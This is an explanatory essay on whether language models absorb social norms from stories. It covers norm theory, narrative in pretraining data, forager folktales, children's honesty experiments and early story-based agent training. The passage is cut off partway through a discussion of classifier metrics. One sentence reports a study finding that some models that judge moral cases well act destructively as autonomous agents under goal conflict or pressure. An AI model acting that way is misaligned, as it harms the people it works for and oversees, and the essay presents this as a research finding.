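# Can language models absorb social norms from stories and fiction?

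## What is a social norm, and when has a language model absorbed one?

Social norms are the unwritten rules of a group, such as waiting your turn, repaying a favour and giving back what you borrow. People pass these rules on by instruction and example, and by telling stories in which characters keep or break them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, which include stories of every kind, from novels and folktales to strangers' accounts of a bad day at work. Models may therefore pick up rules of conduct from these stories. Most of the relevant training experiments date from 2026. To interpret them, we first need to establish what a norm is, what would count as a model having absorbed one, and where stories appear in a model's training.

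### Rules that rest on expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an influential definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule R is a social norm in a population P, for a type of situation S, if enough people in P meet two conditions. First, they know that R exists and applies in S. Second, they prefer to follow R in S if, and only if, they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation must include the prospect of a penalty or a reward.

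Queueing at a bus stop is a good example of a social norm. Everyone would like to board first, but everyone is better off in a line than in a scrum. A newcomer joins at the back because the others did, and because they would object if she walked to the front. If the line turns into a crowd around the door, she will probably push too.

Bicchieri makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. On payoffs alone, defecting is better whatever the other player does. But someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and finally being cheated. This player does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. When both players rank the outcomes this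 way, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

People in real queues seem to follow a rule and not just act out of impatience. *Queuing Among U2 Fans* (Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco, 2008) presented line-jumping scenarios to fans of the rock group who were waiting overnight for good places on the concert floor. *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that the fans were as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. Someone who pushes in behind you doesn't affect your place, so the fans must have been objecting to the breach of first come, first served.

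Psychologists also separate descriptive norms, what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, what people think one ought to do. At a bus stop where everybody crowds the door and everybody grumbles about it, the two have come apart. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed how strongly the descriptive kind can pull by itself. They left handbills on the windscreens of 139 visitors to a hospital car park, whose floor they had either cleaned or strewn with litter. In the littered car park 41% of the drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, against 11% in the clean one. When a passer-by had just dropped a handbill in front of them, which drew their eyes to the floor, the gap grew to 54% against 6%. The general disapproval of littering was the same in every condition. (Bicchieri keeps "descriptive norm" for a narrower class, such as fashions, where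 conforming involves no sacrifice. Research on language models mostly follows Cialdini's usage.)

A story can supply evidence of both kinds. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of a child who watches her sister share a toy and then hears their mother praise the sister. The sharing is evidence of what people do, and the praise is evidence of what they approve of. A learner that tracked only how often characters do something would get many norms wrong, since some behavior, such as cheating, is common even though people condemn it. The human raters in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) expected people to gossip about someone who had broken a norm, but thought that people should not.

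Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes social norms from moral norms by the excuses that people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable ground for not paying one's dues, but a soldier cannot excuse an atrocity by pointing out that others joined in. People follow social norms conditionally and moral norms regardless of what others do, though she grants that the boundary is debatable. By this standard, a language model that returned every borrowed tool regardless of what others did would have a moral rule or a fixed habit, not, strictly speaking, a social norm.

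The definition refers to beliefs and preferences, but Bicchieri treats both as dispositions to act in certain ways in the right circumstances, with or without conscious thought. A researcher can therefore apply the definition to a language model without deciding whether the model has a mind, by changing the information in the prompt about other people's conduct and checking whether the model's choices change.

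### Four levels of absorption

"Absorb" can mean several things. Suppose a model reads a tale in which a farmer borrows his neighbour's axe, keeps it all winter and lets it rust. In spring the farmer's roof falls in, and nobody in the village will lend him a saw. The model might then do any of the following.

1. Recognise the norm in the story. It picks out the villagers' refusal as their answer to the business with the axe, and not as meanness or bad luck.
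2. State the norm. It produces the rule that the tale never spells out: return what you borrow, promptly and in good order.
3. Judge new cases by it. It finds fault with a student who keeps a borrowed phone charger, and excuses one who returned a ladder late because the owner was abroad.
4. Act on it. Working as a software agent, it has the use of a colleague's computer for one job, and it gives the machine back when the job is done, although nobody has asked and the next job would go faster with it.

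Success at one level is weak evidence for the next. A model can notice that the villagers are angry and still draw the wrong rule from it, such as that one should never lend tools to farmers. It can also have the right rule but apply it clumsily. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an example from outside ethics. The folklorist Vladimir Propp analysed folktales as sequences drawn from 31 standard plot functions, such as the hero leaving home. Models could explain Propp's scheme in general terms, but when applying it to actual stories, they confused functions with character types and left out important functions.

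The widest gap seems to be between judging and acting. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures it by giving a model two matched versions of a scenario. The model first judges, as an observer, what would be right, and then has to choose what to do as the agent. The paper compares this choice with the model's own earlier judgment and finds that the two sometimes conflict. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents, and some models that score well on tests of moral judgment act destructively when goals conflict or when others put pressure on them.

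Some tests that mention action do not reach the fourth level. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about someone's misconduct: whether it is right to report it, what people would do, and "Do you report?" The answer to the last question is a declared intention, which is closer to conduct than a judgment of somebody else, though the model still only produces words.

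In people, too, beliefs about a norm often don't match behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites research in which beliefs about honesty, which most people acquire in childhood, often failed to correlate with honest behaviour. What people think others expect of them tends to predict their conduct better than their private convictions do. Much norm-following is also automatic, so someone may keep to a rule for years without ever putting it into words. Even a norm that shapes behaviour can be hard to observe. *The Rules We Live By* describes the Ik, a starving people who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help that they would then have to repay. An onlooker would have seen no reciprocity, even though the norm of reciprocity was shaping what they did.

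### Where stories enter training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It does this by reducing the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The penalty for each token is near zero when the model gave that token a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

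That formula doesn't refer to norms, but predicting the next word can depend on them. In the sentence "He had let the axe rust, so when he asked for the saw, his neighbour …", a model needs some grasp of how people treat careless borrowers to give "refused" a higher probability than "smiled". Across billions of sentences, a good predictor could plausibly reach the first three levels. It doesn't follow that it would reach the fourth, because the same procedure trains the model to continue the farmer's excuses just as well as the neighbour's complaint, without favouring either.

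Training on general text in this way, over trillions of tokens, is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage of training on text they chose for some purpose. Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. In one common form, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In another, called reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

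Stories enter a language model mainly during pretraining, in bulk and mixed with other web text. Researchers who want to study the effect of a particular set of stories can add it later, in midtraining or through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that look like ordinary text rather than chat. Post-training material is mostly dialogue and tasks, but developers can include stories there too. A user can also paste a story into the prompt of a finished model. This doesn't change the weights, so any influence the story has lasts only while it remains in the context.

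### How much narrative the training data holds

A narrative is a text in which characters act through a sequence of events in a setting, whether or not the events happened. Narratives therefore include nonfiction, such as a court report or a forum post about a quarrel with a landlord. Liu and colleagues found researchers applying theories of literary storytelling to news, political messages and social media. Narrative, rather than fiction alone, is the relevant category for norms because a true account of a neighbour's bad behaviour may convey a rule as clearly as a fable does.

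Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, made the first detailed map of narrative in such data. They used Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens, and treated narrative as a matter of degree, with three elements divided into 11 dimensions:

| Element | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Agency | telling events through a character's perspective; emotion; thought; change in a character's condition; conflict |
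| Setting | concreteness; anchoring in time; anchoring in place; sensory detail |
| Events | order in time; cause and effect |

They labelled 400 three-sentence passages by hand, checked three language models against those labels, and had one of the models, Gemma, label 25,000 more. They then trained NarraBERT, a pair of small classifiers that need little compute, on Gemma's labels and ran it over 13,292,499 passages from about 3.7 million documents to produce a scored collection called NarraDolma. NarraBERT's agreement with the human labels averaged 0.68 across the agency and setting dimensions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two humans reached 0.75 for agency and 0.69 for setting, so the classifier comes close to human agreement, which is itself not very high.

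We can't estimate the share of Dolma that is narrative from this study, because Johnson and colleagues drew three quarters of their passages from text that an earlier classifier had marked as probably narrative. Even in this sample, the agency scores cluster near the bottom of the scale. Passages centred on a perceiving mind are much rarer on the web than passages with dates and place names.

Posts from the discussion site Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, score high on character perspective and conflict, and low on anchoring in time. Wikipedia shows the reverse pattern. Text about crime and law scores high on conflict but low on perspective, as one would expect of court reporting. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections are most strongly written from someone's point of view. These labels are only a rough guide,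 though. Reddit documents vary slightly more than the full sample does (a standard deviation of 1.09, compared with 1), so a developer who simply added more Reddit posts would get a very mixed set of documents.

None of the map's 11 dimensions records whether anyone in the passage approves or disapproves of what a character does, which is what separates an injunctive norm from a mere event. Three sentences are also a short window, since in the tale of the axe the borrowing and the village's response could easily be pages apart.

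A map of the data also doesn't show how the data affects a model. Liu and colleagues concluded that the effect of the amount and type of narrative in pretraining remained "largely uninvestigated", even for tasks such as writing and understanding stories, let alone for conduct. They cite one suggestive result: models' factual errors read more like stories than their accurate answers do, possibly because models default to narrative when they lack facts. They also found that researchers almost never pretrain models on stories. The only example in their survey used Irish and Gaelic folktales to train a small model of an older type to classify the tales and guess the storyteller's sex.

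## What do folktales teach about cooperation, and do listeners act on it?

Researchers studied how stories affect people long before language models existed. Most of them recorded what traditional tales are about and whether communities that tell certain tales behave differently from others. This evidence can suggest that tales shape conduct, but it can't establish it, because the conduct may just as well have shaped the tales. To test for an effect, researchers need to read a story to some people and not to others, then compare how they behave. Psychologists have run such experiments on children's honesty and sharing, with mixed results.

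### The Agta and their storytellers

The Agta are hunter-gatherers in north-eastern Luzon, in the Philippines. They fish for most of their living, stay in camps averaging about 50 people, and trade part of what they catch and gather for rice. In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) studied 18 of these camps to test an idea about how people come to cooperate.

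Cooperation often fails because somebody can enjoy the benefit without doing the work. But it can also fail when everyone would gain from it, because nobody knows what the others will do. Each person then needs to know both the rule and that the others know it. Smith and colleagues propose that storytelling spreads this second kind of knowledge. When an elder tells a tale to the whole camp, everybody hears the rule and sees everybody else hear it. The listeners then have expectations about one another, which Bicchieri treats as the basis of a social norm. Somebody who reads the tale alone can learn the rule but not who else has heard it, and a language model in training is in much the same position.

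The team asked three elders for stories they normally tell children and each other, and heard four over three nights. In one, the sun (male) and the moon (female) quarrel over who should light the sky. They fight, and the moon proves as strong as the sun, so they agree to share the work, one by day and the other by night. Listeners have to infer from the plot that men and women are equals who ought to divide their labour, because nobody in the tale says so.

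Another tale is about a wild pig and a sea cow, best friends who race each other until the sea cow injures its legs. The pig carries its friend down to the sea, and they race again, the pig on land and the sea cow in the water. The norm here is that a lucky person should help an unlucky friend. In a third tale, a monkey leads the other animals in killing a giant by luring it into a cave where they have hidden nests of bees and ants. The other animals congratulate the monkey, then remind him that the monkey-eating eagle could still catch him. Anthropologists call this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the group keeps its ablest member from dominating the rest.

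The lesson of the fourth tale depends heavily on the interpreter. An ant with wings decides that she is too good for the other ants. The bird, the wasp, the mosquito and the butterfly all turn her away, so she goes home, and the ants welcome her as their queen. Smith and colleagues list this tale under social equality and group cohesion, but a stranger might well read it as a story about why winged ants deserve to rule. It helps to know that the Agta value equality highly, which an outsider, whether human or machine, may not know.

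To see whether the Agta were unusual, the team collected 89 stories from seven forager societies and sorted them by subject. About 70% concerned social behaviour, meaning that they prescribed norms or coordinated what people expect of each other. The category is broad, though, and coders have some latitude in deciding what a tale prescribes, as the winged ant suggests.

The researchers then tested whether storytelling was associated with cooperation. They asked 297 people to name the best storytellers in their camp, as many as they liked, and had 290 people play a game for rice. Each player sat in private in front of photographs of up to ten camp-mates, with one token for every photograph. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, about a meal, and the player could keep it or give it to a particular camp-mate. This let the researchers see who favoured whom, which they couldn't do in the better-known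 public goods game, where players contribute anonymously to a common pot. The Agta valued rice, whereas in early trials with honey sticks they thought so little of the prize that they handed it out to children. On average, players kept 62.6% of their tokens, but some kept everything and others gave everything away.

Camps with more nominated storytellers were more generous. The team gave each camp a score that adjusted for its size, so a camp of ten people who each received two nominations would score 0.2. The actual scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.21. Each increase of 0.01 was associated with 2.2 percentage points more rice given away, after adjusting for camp size, how closely members were related, and which of two municipalities the camp was in. That is a difference of about 39 points across the full range, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 69 points. The 18 camps are therefore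 enough to detect a link but too few to show how strong it is.

These findings also don't show what causes what. A camp whose members get on well may simply spend more evenings telling stories. Smith and colleagues checked this in 11 camps where they knew how often people spent time together, and the link between storytelling and cooperation held. But nobody recorded how many stories people told, or whether the good storytellers told the ones about sharing. The storytelling score is also open to doubt. Since people could name as many storytellers as they liked, it measures how many names they offered, and people who give away more rice may also name more storytellers. In some camps everyone named somebody, and in one camp 62.5% named nobody. The researchers interpret such gaps as real differences in skill, which is possible. They describe their findings as "largely correlational", and suggest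 following camps as storytellers join and leave, or telling people a cooperative story just before they play the game.

Skilled storytellers also received social benefits. When 291 Agta named the people they would most like to live with, the odds of choosing a skilled storyteller were 1.95 times the odds of choosing anyone else. The equivalent figure was 2.02 for the chooser's parents, children and siblings, and 1.5 for good fishers. Players also gave skilled storytellers more of the rice. Skilled storytellers had 0.53 more living children on average than other people of similar age, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.96. Telling stories well takes time and practice, and everyone in the camp benefits, so one would expect people to leave it to others unless they gained from it themselves. Smith and colleagues see these rewards as the answer to that evolutionary puzzle. But people may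 have valued the storytellers for being entertaining or for knowing where to find fish, rather than for spreading norms.

### What recurs and what varies

Scalise Sugiyama (2017), in *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies*, argues that foragers teach through storytelling, and that anthropologists who reported hardly any teaching among them were looking for something like a classroom. A good storyteller faces the audience, exaggerates voice and gesture, repeats the important parts and checks that people are following, much as adults do when they show something to an infant. Among the Crow of North America, listeners had to answer "yes" every sentence or two, and the teller stopped if nobody answered, assuming they had all fallen asleep.

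Social norms are among the most common subjects of these performances, along with animals, warfare and local geography. Sometimes people tell a tale instead of reprimanding someone. If a Jicarilla Apache boy played with his older sister, which their customs discouraged, his elders would tell him a few pointed stories about the mishaps that follow from such behaviour. They evidently expected him to work out why they were telling him.

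Forager tales often deal with hunger and the sharing of food. Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Frugal (Re)Past*, searched 24 collections of forager folklore and found information about the risk of going hungry in 23 of them. A collection counted if it condemned greed or praised generosity, but also if it merely mentioned a famine, so the count doesn't show that 23 peoples tell stories in favour of sharing. Most of the collections also came from the Americas. Individual tales are better evidence that some foragers tell stories against hoarding food. The Yukaghir of Siberia tell of an old man who kills a fat elk, hides it in an abandoned hut and pretends to be dying, so that his family will lay him out there and he can eat it all himself. They see smoke and find him cooking. His wife sends a ptarmigan to claw him, and later beats him over the head with a poker. In a Kwakiutl tale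 from the Pacific coast of Canada, Heron eats every salmon he catches while his children starve, until one of them shoots him.

How often a people tells stories about starvation seems to depend on how they live. The anthropologist Franz Boas, cited by Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama, noticed that Kwakiutl starvation stories came mostly from the tribes at the heads of the inlets. Tribes near the open sea, where seals, salmon and halibut were plentiful, had far fewer.

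European fairy tales vary too, even between countries with much in common. *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales* (Morollon Diaz-Faes, Murteira and Ruskov, 2024) compares 30 tales each from the German collection of the Brothers Grimm, an Italian collection and a Portuguese one, all in English translations from the 1880s. The researchers listed words that stand for particular values and used a program to count them. Words for mothers, brothers, love and law were common in all three collections. The researchers take these as references to benevolence (care for the people close to you) and conformity (respect for what others expect). Other values were emphasized more in some collections than in others. Words for justice appeared 107 times in the German tales, 56 times in the Italian and 19 times in the Portuguese. Words for loyalty appeared 57 times in the German tales and 6 times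 in the Italian. The German sample is about a third longer, but that explains little of these differences.

The program also measured which value words appear in similar contexts. Piety and empathy did so in the Italian and Portuguese tales but not in the German ones. Morollon Diaz-Faes and colleagues tentatively suggest that the difference between Catholic and Protestant traditions explains this.

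Word counts like these measure which topics come up in tales, not whether the tales present them as good or bad. The researchers deliberately counted negative references as well, so a wicked stepmother adds to the score for benevolence. The tales from the three countries may also look alike partly because the Italian and Portuguese collectors were following the Grimms' example. Still, some of the variation looks real. Several of the Grimms' best-known tales, such as "Faithful Johannes", celebrate a servant's devotion to a master. The Agta tell their children about a monkey whose friends humble him in his moment of triumph. Both peoples have stories about how to treat those above and below you, but a child would get quite different advice from each set.

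### Learning a rule from someone who breaks it

Many of these tales have a hero whom listeners should not imitate. The trickster, often an animal such as Coyote or Crow, is lazy, steals food, breaks promises to share, eats until he is ill and feels no shame. Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama describe him as a universal figure in forager folklore. People in the Yukon told stories in which Crow got into trouble for wanting too much food and sex, as a reminder that moderation was one of their most important values.

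Showing someone break a norm is a good way for a story to convey it, because a norm that everyone follows is hard to notice. If all the hunters in a tale share their meat, a listener may not realise that they had a choice. If one of them hides an elk, the others' reaction shows both the rule and the consequences of breaking it. An Inuit tale does this in a few lines. Kasiagsak, a poor hunter and habitual liar, tells his camp that he has found a dead whale. They travel a long way to fetch it, find no whale, and kill him on the spot.

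Not all trickster tales are so clear. People admire the trickster's intelligence even as they condemn his behaviour, and the story usually spends the most time on him. A listener who took the main character as a model would learn to steal. The ending and the storyteller both help prevent this. According to Scalise Sugiyama, Jicarilla elders who told children about Coyote also advised them not to be foolish like him. Zuñi tellers, in the south-western United States, never address the lesson to the audience directly, and instead convey their view of the characters through the way they tell the story.

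Most printed transcriptions leave out gesture and tone of voice, and some editors also cut the repetitions because they consider them clutter. As a result, the published folktales used to train a language model describe Coyote's misdeeds in full but often omit the disapproving gestures of the elder telling the story.

Societies also differ in whether their tales punish the trickster. In *Folklore*, the economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) found that communities whose tales do so more often are more trusting and more prosperous today. They used the folklorist Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of more than 2,000 motifs, or recurring episodes and images, in almost 1,000 societies. They also found that people whose ancestral tales present challenges and competitions as more likely to do harm than good are more risk-averse and less entrepreneurial.

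The same patterns appear among the children of immigrants. These people grew up under the laws and markets of a different country, so the institutions of their parents' country can't easily explain their attitudes. But this doesn't show that the stories shaped those attitudes. Immigrant parents pass on trust or caution through their everyday behaviour, whether or not they tell folktales. The attitudes may also explain the stories, since a community that already dislikes cheats would presumably enjoy hearing about their downfall. As with the Agta, the tales and the behaviour are correlated, and it takes an experiment to find out whether one produces the other.

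### What children do after a moral story

Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, ran the first such experiment on honesty, with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed which toys were on it from their sounds. Then the experimenter put down a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to look, and left the room for a minute to fetch a book. Hidden cameras recorded 198 children peeking. The experimenter came back, covered the toy, read the child a story, and then asked whether the child had peeked.

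Three of the four stories were about lying or honesty. In "Pinocchio", the puppet's nose grows when he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a real wolf appears, and it eats him and his sheep. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", the boy admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises him for telling the truth. The fourth story, "The Tortoise and the Hare", has nothing to do with lying and served as the control.

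Only the Washington story made a detectable difference. About half of the children who had peeked confessed after hearing it, compared with about 30% in the control group. The odds of confessing were about three times as high (odds ratio 3.13, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92), but the confession rate was less than twice as high.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the praise made the difference, so they rewrote the ending to test this. In the new version, George lies, his father finds out, and George loses his axe. They read it to 60 more children, and the confession rate did not differ significantly from the control. This fits their explanation, but they did not compare the two Washington stories directly, and the lack of a significant difference from the control does not show that the new version worked less well than the original.

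The design also makes it hard to separate the story's effect from that of the experimenter's instructions. Before asking about the toy, she told the children to be like George Washington, or not to be like Pinocchio. She asked the control group to tell the truth too, but didn't mention a character as an example.

Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, found that a positive story increased confessions even when nobody told the children whom to resemble. They randomly assigned 108 children aged five and six to three groups of 36, and used stories about Chinese figures. In the positive story, a boy confesses to picking flowers and his uncle praises him. In the negative one, a boy lies about how he peeled some walnuts and his father punishes him. All the children had peeked. After the positive story, 13 of the 36 confessed (36.1%),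 compared with 5 after the negative story (13.9%) and 3 after a story about sword practice (8.3%).

A second study by the same team tested whether a plain request would work as well as a story. When the experimenter told no story but said she would be happy if the child told the truth, 5 of 35 peekers confessed. When she told the positive story first, 13 of 35 did. The story seems to have influenced children more than an adult's stated wish did, though the groups were small. The children who heard the story also spent longer with the experimenter before they had to answer, which Sai and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the result.

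Results elsewhere are mixed. Sai and colleagues review two further Canadian experiments in which positive stories made children more truthful about someone else's misdeed, and a Romanian one in which neither positive nor negative stories increased confessions. In Singapore, positive stories helped three- and four-year-olds but not five- and six-year-olds. One experiment found an effect only when children were encouraged to be like the hero, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese result. The results may depend on whether the characters are people or animals, or whether the story comes from the child's own culture, but nobody has tested these explanations properly.

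Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, report what looks like the largest effect. In their study of 160 Chinese children aged seven to eleven, they classed 79.2% of those who heard the Washington story as honest, compared with 42.6% of the control group. But they also counted as honest the children who had never peeked and truthfully said so, and each child decided whether to peek before hearing any story. A group that happened to contain fewer peekers would therefore look more honest whatever story it heard. The paper also gives different figures for the control group in different comparisons, so its numbers deserve less weight than those of the other two teams.

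Cautionary tales made no detectable difference in any of the three experiments, yet traditional societies have relied on them for as long as anyone has recorded their stories. One reason may be that the children had already broken the rule when they heard the story, so a tale in which a father punishes his son could remind them that adults punish. Sai and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A story about the dangers of lying might have more effect on a child who has nothing to hide yet, but none of these experiments tested whether a story stops children from peeking. They also measured behaviour minutes after a stranger read the story once, whereas a Jicarilla child heard about Coyote year after year from people who would notice if he behaved like Coyote.

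The evidence that stories change behaviour is weaker for sharing. *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?* (Larsen, Lee and Ganea, 2018) compared two versions of a story about sharing, one with human characters and one with animals. The study had 96 children aged four to six, in three groups of 32 (Kidscreen, *Study*, 2017). One group heard each version, and the third heard a book about seeds. Each child could give away some of ten stickers before the reading and some of another ten afterwards. Children who heard the human version gave away more the second time, and those who heard the animal version gave away less.

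Giving also fell in the group that heard about seeds, as Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* points out, so the result doesn't show that talking animals make children selfish. Children were apparently reluctant to give twice, and the animal story didn't overcome that. The University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin* adds that, among those who heard the animal story, the children who thought of the animals as humanlike shared more. This is only a correlation, because the researchers chose which book a child heard but not how the child thought about animals. Those children may have been more generous to begin with.

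A similar study, *The Animals in Moral Tales* (Russell and Cain, 2022), did not find the advantage of human characters. Each of 179 children aged three to seven heard one of four books, which had either human or animal characters and were about either sharing or being busy. Children in all four groups gave away more stickers after the story than before, and the human sharing story increased giving no more than the others. Without the comparison groups, this would have looked like proof that stories about sharing work. The two studies differed in sample and age range, so this one doesn't fully refute the earlier one, but the case against animal characters now looks weak. It would also be surprising if animal characters taught so poorly, since none of the four Agta tales has a human in it.

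Making the hero resemble the listener hasn't helped either. In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, Kruse, Faller and Read (2020) compared two stories about sharing, one nominally personalised and one not, with a control story. Children retold both sharing stories in more detail than the control, but those who heard the personalised one shared no more than the other children.

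## How were machines first taught norms from stories?

The psychologists read children a story and then watched how the children behaved. From 2016, computer scientists tried something similar with software agents. These programs were much simpler than today's chatbots and couldn't learn directly from a story, so people first had to turn the stories into rewards or labels. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but it exposed problems that better models don't automatically solve.

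### Rewards for following the plot

Because it is difficult to write down everything a machine should not do, Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* that a program able to understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that earned or lost points for its actions in a simulated world.

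The paper's main example, quoted in everwas' blog post *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016), is a robot that has to fetch a prescription for someone who is too ill to go out. The robot earns a large reward for getting the drug and loses a little for every action it takes. Because the scoring includes no penalty for robbery, the best plan may be to rob the pharmacy, which is quicker than waiting for the pharmacist.

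To design a better reward, the researchers needed to know how people usually do such things. Riedl had already built a program for this, called Scheherazade. Crowd workers each write a short account of the same kind of occasion, such as a meal in a restaurant. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that don't fit any group. It then works out which events come before others (people order drinks before they eat) and which never occur in the same story. From this it builds a plot graph, a map of the orders in which events usually happen. A second program, Quixote, expands the graph into a tree of every complete story the graph allows. The agent earns a reward for each action that moves it along a branch of the tree.

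Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, simulated the errand in Pharmacy World, which has a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent can withdraw or steal money, and buy or steal drugs. To get a prescription it needs a medical examination, which fails a quarter of the time, and without a prescription it can buy only a weaker drug. The researchers drew this plot graph by hand instead of collecting stories from a crowd, and it allowed 213 stories. Each new event along the tree earned the agent 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that include it, so an event in every story earned 10 points and an event in half of them earned 5. The agent lost a point for anything else.

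After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. If the clinic's examination failed, it visited the doctor after the bank. If both visits failed, which would happen in about one run in 16, it bought the weak drug. None of these routes involved stealing. Robbery was still the shortest way to get the drug, but the agent would now miss most of the events that earned points if it stole.

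Riedl explained that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories, in remarks reproduced in GreaterWrong's link post about the paper. The agent acted as the norm requires but reached none of the other three levels of absorption. It had only a habit because it had no expectations about other people.

The same method can teach an agent to commit a robbery. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) wanted to make game characters behave believably, and used 60 crowdsourced stories about a bank robber, John, and a teller, Sally. When the agent was rewarded only for John leaving with the money, it had him walk in, open the till and leave without interacting with anyone. With a reward based on the stories, the agent acted out the robbery the way people tell it.

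The result for the pharmacy therefore depended on what the stories were about. The method copies the usual course of events, good or bad, so at most it learns something like a descriptive norm. According to Georgia Tech's press release (2016), Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist. In the bank stories, the protagonist is the robber. Trickster tales present the same difficulty, but Quixote has no elder to tell it not to be like Coyote. Asked on the radio programme Science Friday whether the researchers were putting their own values into the robot, Riedl replied that the values came from whomever they chose to tell the stories.

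The system also had trouble connecting words to actions. It compared each sentence in the stories with the actions in the simulation, and treated them as the same event if they were similar enough. When the researchers set a low threshold for similarity, the program credited the agent with many different events every time John showed Sally his gun. The agent's path still technically matched a story, but people would have found the behaviour odd. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) also objects that stories may not contain enough detail to guide a complicated activity such as driving.

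### Goofus and Gallant

Quixote needed a new set of stories for every task, and collecting them was expensive. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) instead looked for existing stories that showed which behaviour was right. They chose *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run for decades in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. It shows two boys in the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so researchers can label a behaviour by which boy is acting.

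The team took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because manners had changed. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a program couldn't tell the answer from the name. They trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The classifiers had to label the behaviour in a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" as normative (in line with social expectations) or not.

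The best classifier used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It scored 90.8% on the unseen sentences, compared with 61.4% before any training on the comic. Twenty people scored only 81.8%, but they judged something slightly different, whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. That depends on what people commonly do, whereas the comic shows what children ought to do. Plenty of children interrupt their friends, for example, so few adults would find it surprising even though it is bad manners.

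A high score on the comic could partly reflect the way its writers describe each boy. The team therefore tested the classifiers, without further training, on two other collections. One was *Plotto*, a 1928 manual of ready-made plot points for writers, such as a man forging a friend's name to escape his debts. The researchers removed racist and misogynistic entries, asked five people to label each of the remaining 900, and kept the 555 on which at least four agreed. The other was a set of 445 sentences from fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*, all with unanimous labels. Leaving out the disputed cases made both tests easier than judging behaviour in real life, where people often disagree.

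### Did the lessons carry over?

The BERT classifier was 74.1% accurate on *Plotto*, but accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of borrowers in a village return their tools, a program that always answers "returned" is 95% accurate, even though it never identifies a borrower who doesn't.

Frazier and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for this:

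MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

One of the two labels counts as positive and the other as negative. TP and TN are the numbers of positive and negative cases that the program labels correctly. FP is the number of negative cases it labels positive, and FN is the number of positive cases it labels negative. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than guessing, and −1 means every answer is wrong.

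Another classifier, an older type of neural network, reached 74.8% accuracy after extra training on *Plotto* itself, but its coefficient was only 0.10. It can have done little more than repeat the more common label. The study's other figures imply that about 26% of the plot points had the rarer label, so a program that always gave the more common one would score about 74%, the same as BERT.

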